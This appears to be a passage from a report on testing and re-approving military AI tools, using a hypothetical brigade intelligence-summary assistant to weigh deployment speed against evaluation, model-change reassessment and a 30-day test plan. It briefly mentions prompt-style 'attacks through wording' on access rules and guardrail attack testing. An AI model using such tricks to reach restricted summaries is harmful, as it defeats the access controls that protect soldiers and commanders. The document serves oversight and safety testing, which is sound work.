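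The strategy also names testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to remove. The Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute or refer blockers upwards for immediate resolution.

One argument for deploying quickly is that delay can do harm. If a new model would catch reports that the old one misses, soldiers are in more danger each day they go without it. The Department of War argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants to give operators AI, collect feedback within days and update faster than an enemy can adapt. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth similarly says that barriers in testing and contracting are themselves operational risks.

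The War on the Rocks commentary criticises the strategy but describes many of the barriers as long overdue for removal. A single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. A supplier may replace its model several times in that period, and a review that approves only obsolete models doesn't protect anyone.

The same commentary sets out the main objections. The board can waive a rule, but it can't supply the testers, computers and data that a proper evaluation needs. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half, and the office later dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. CDAO's responsible-AI office began building clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff too. Fast deployment may also defeat its purpose, because operators who discover a model's faults in the field may stop using it.

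A rough calculation shows when a test is worth the delay. Suppose analysts ask the invented assistant 200 questions a day and the current model gets 4 per cent wrong, or eight a day. The new model will get either 2 per cent or 6 per cent wrong, but nobody knows which. A reliable test takes ten days. If the new model is better, the delay costs 40 extra wrong answers. If it is worse and the brigade adopts it untested, it adds four wrong answers a day. If analysts take 90 days to notice, that makes 360. The test reduces the expected number of errors if the chance that the new model is worse exceeds 10 per cent:

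360 × *p* > 40 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 0.1

This assumes that all errors are equally bad and that analysts will eventually notice the decline. Missed reports can go unnoticed, which strengthens the case for testing. If the current model were failing badly during a battle, the delay would do much more harm, and the brigade might reasonably skip the test. The case for speed is therefore strongest for urgent needs and for faults that users can see, and weak for a tool like the assistant, whose worst error is an omission.

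Waiving a test doesn't remove the hazard it was meant to examine, so the decision file should record the test, the hazard, the reason for the waiver and the person who accepted the risk.

Britain is speeding up too. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) describes a three-month procurement route for software and AI that opened in April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* describes a taskforce that reports to the head of the armed forces and has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. One of its first jobs is to process intelligence quickly, which is close to the report assistant's task. It is unclear whether the exemptions extend to JSP 936.

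War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) argues that rapid investment could undermine British security unless the government adds safeguards such as mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces use AI.

### Changes that reopen the analysis

Approval applies to a particular system in a particular use. The Ministry of Defence requires a new ethical risk assessment when a material change alters the overall risk. After developers update the AI, testers must check its existing behaviour as well as any new behaviour, because training on new data can make a model lose an ability.

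| Change | What reopens | What the team can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Causes that involve the output, and users' trust in it | User stories, losses, control diagram and written tests |
| Data store | Retrieval, access, and old or false reports | Trials of overrides and fallbacks |
| User group | Every step that a person performs | Search tests, if the new users ask similar questions |
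| Connected tools | Control actions, permissions and the means of stopping the system | Analysis of steps that the tool does not affect |
| Mission | Losses, severity ratings and pass marks | Search results, if the reports and questions are similar |

A change of mission can require repeating more of the analysis than any other change, even if the software stays the same. If the brigade starts using the assistant to plan evacuations of wounded soldiers, a soldier may die because of an hour's delay. A failure rate that was acceptable for supply convoys may then be too high, so testers may need to run more trials.

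Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them. Patrols may adopt new place names, or a militia may change how it hides bombs. Kapusta and colleagues therefore want reassessment at regular intervals, as well as after major changes and newly discovered risks, which an incident elsewhere can reveal. For example, the brigade's approval might expire after 90 days, which would force a review even if nobody had reported a problem.

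If a system operates outside acceptable bounds, the Ministry of Defence requires users to take it out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The brigade should decide in advance who can order the withdrawal at any hour, including at night.

### Replacing the report assistant's model

Suppose the supplier replaces the language model that writes the assistant's summaries. The new one writes better, accepts photographs and can send messages. The team first confirms that the search software, including its embedding model, has not changed. The developers then switch off message sending, since nobody has analysed it. The team works through the rest:

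| Item | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Route summary and quick answer stories | Stand | The analysts' task is the same |
| Misuse stories | Stand, with one addition | The targeting officer could now submit a photograph and ask who is in it |
| H-1: threat not weighed | Reopens for writing and checking | The new model may leave out different details, and better prose may make this harder to notice |
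| H-2: convoy still waiting | Reopens for refusals and slow answers | The new model may refuse different questions |
| H-3: unauthorised access to summaries | Reopens for attacks through wording | The access rules have not changed, but the model's response to a trick may have |
| R-1 tests of the report list | Run again | The list does not depend on the language model, but the tests are automatic and may expose an accidental change |
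| R-2 tests of dates and sources | Run again | The new model writes the claims that need links |
| User trials | Run again with new errors | The old model's mistakes may be easier to spot |
| Trials of the fallback search | Short check | The search works without the language model |

The analysis of the data manager's work, the radio and the drivers' orders also still applies. In the earlier 80-hour test plan, testers spent 25 hours writing search tests, which they can now reuse. Repeating the rest of the plan in full would take 55 hours.

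The testers should compare the two models question by question. Suppose the old model got 20 of 500 questions wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong. The new model has corrected 14 of the old errors but made nine new ones:

20 − 14 + 9 = 15

If any of the nine new errors is a missed threat, the new model could be more dangerous despite its better score. The improvement may also be luck, since a split at least as uneven as 14 to nine would occur about 40 per cent of the time if the models were equally good. The team should therefore read all nine errors before it recommends the change.

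### A short version for a 30-day limit

The team can meet a 30-day limit if it prepares before the model arrives. It needs up-to-date user stories, an activity diagram, automated tests with pass marks, and analysts who have agreed to take part. One possible timetable is:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Find out what has changed, switch off new abilities that nobody needs, and decide which hazards reopen |
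| 4–5 | Hold a half-day session with users and engineers on those hazards |
| 6–12 | Run all the automated tests and spend a day attacking the guardrails |
| 13–18 | Run a short user trial |
| 19–25 | Fix faults and repeat the tests they affect |
| 26–30 | Review the file and decide |

Sorting changes quickly at the start leaves more time for the ones that matter. Dstl's ethical risk toolkit also begins with a triage assessment, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024).

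The short version loses most of the evidence about people. A trial with 15 wrong summaries among 75, at five minutes each, takes just over six hours instead of 25. Even if analysts catch all 15 errors, the result can't rule out a miss rate of 18 per cent. A trial of a few days also can't show what happens after weeks of good summaries, when analysts may stop opening the sources. It leaves no time for a full exercise with an opposing team, and little for an outside review. If the team finds a serious fault on day 24, it may not have time to fix it and retest the system.

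The brigade can partly make up for this by limiting the approval. It could run both models for a few weeks, basing convoy advice only on the old model's summaries, and have someone compare the two each day. The old model must stay available, and the brigade should practise switching back to it. If the test results are not ready by day 30, the brigade could start using the new model for low-stakes work such as newsletters and keep the old one for convoy advice.
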